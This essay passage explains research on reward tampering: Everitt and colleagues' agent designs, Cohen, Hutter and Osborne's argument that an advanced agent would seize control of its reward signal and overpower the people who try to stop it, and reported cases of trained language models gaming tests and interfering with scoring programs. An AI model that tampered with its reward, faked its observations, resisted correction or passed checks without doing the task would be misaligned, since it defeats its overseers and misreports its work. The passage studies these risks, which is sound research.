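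The agent in the second row is the realistic agent from the 2016 theorem, and it faithfully pursues the wrong goal. The agent in the third row plans much as the ignorant agent did. It accepts correction because it sees no harm in a change of goal, and the ignorant chess program might have typed the command for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. That seems right, and it means that judging plans by the current reward cannot by itself provide both kinds of safety.

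The fourth agent's weakness is its incentive to learn more about what the user intends, which might lead it to interrogate her. Its designers also have to give it an accurate account of how her behaviour reveals what she wants. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the last two designs. The combined agent would learn the intended reward but would not resist changes to the way it learns, so people could switch the learning off if it caused trouble.

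None of this stops an agent from falsifying its observations. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape little pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One remedy is to calculate the reward from what the agent believes about the world rather than what the camera shows. For example, a car that knows its GPS is faulty won't believe it has arrived just because the GPS shows it at its destination. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misreads them, the agent can exploit the errors instead.

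The guarantees also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, so they don't apply if people can read the function and respond to it. They establish only that an agent pursuing the objective its designers chose has nothing to gain by tampering. Training may not produce such an agent, because an agent trained on a reward can end up with a different motive.

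### What if the reward signal is all the agent has to go on?

An agent can judge plans by its current reward function only if it has one that it can consult. Many agents instead have to infer their goal from the rewards people send them. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would try to take control of its reward.

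Cohen and colleagues explain that the agent's evidence about its goal is ambiguous. If people send a large reward whenever the kitchen is clean, the agent may conclude that its goal is to have a clean kitchen or to have the reward sent. Both explanations fit everything it has seen. It could compare them by arranging for the reward to arrive while the kitchen is dirty, but then it would receive the reward, as the second explanation predicts, and no observation can refute that explanation.

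A simple example shows why the agent might run the test. Suppose it gives each explanation a probability of one half and has 100 days left. Cleaning is worth 5 a day on either explanation, so cleaning every day is worth 500. Controlling the signal is worth 8 a day if the reward itself is the goal, and nothing if the goal is a clean kitchen. If the agent spends the first day testing, it expects 800 if the reward is the goal and 99 × 5 = 495 if a clean kitchen is, an average of 647.5. An agent that cared only about the first day would not run the test, because testing has an expected value of 4 that day and cleaning is worth 5.

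The argument needs several assumptions. The agent must think of the second explanation and not be strongly biased against it. It must plan far enough ahead for the test to be worthwhile, and the test must take few resources. Some available action must give the agent control of the signal, and the agent must be able to overcome people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* states the last assumption as the claim that an advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible. It also notes that the assumptions don't all hold for a system that can take only a few restricted actions.

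Given all these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues conclude in an article reprinted by The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The ambiguity seems real, and more rewards of the same kind won't remove it. The assumption about bias is more doubtful. The argument would be much weaker if a designer could make the agent strongly favour explanations about kitchens, but nobody has shown how to do this reliably for a very capable learner. Turner would also object that many trained agents don't form explanations of their reward at all, so the argument applies most clearly to agents that plan in order to maximise it.

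Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid the problem and raise concerns about each. The five are myopia (planning only a short way ahead), imitating people, choosing at random among fairly good actions, avoiding risk, and inferring the goal from human behaviour. Myopia would stop the agent in the calculation from running the test, but an agent that looks only one day ahead is of little use for any job whose benefits take longer to arrive.

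### Tampering by trained models

Most of these results concern idealised planners, and tests of trained language models in 2025 and 2026 bear on them only indirectly. Testers have found that capable models sometimes pursue the score instead of the task, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models have looked for hidden answers, and others have written code that passes a test without solving the problem or have interfered with the scoring program.

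These tests show that models can find such methods and will sometimes use them without being asked. That makes it harder to dismiss tampering as purely theoretical. But the tests don't establish why a model does this, or that any model would protect its present goals from correction or take control of its own training.

The remedies are also hard to apply to language models. Engineers can program a grid-world agent to judge its plans by its current reward function because they write the code that compares plans. In a language model, training produces whatever the model uses to choose its actions. Developers therefore have no direct way to make it plan like one of Everitt and colleagues' safer agents, although they can keep the answers and the scoring program out of its reach.
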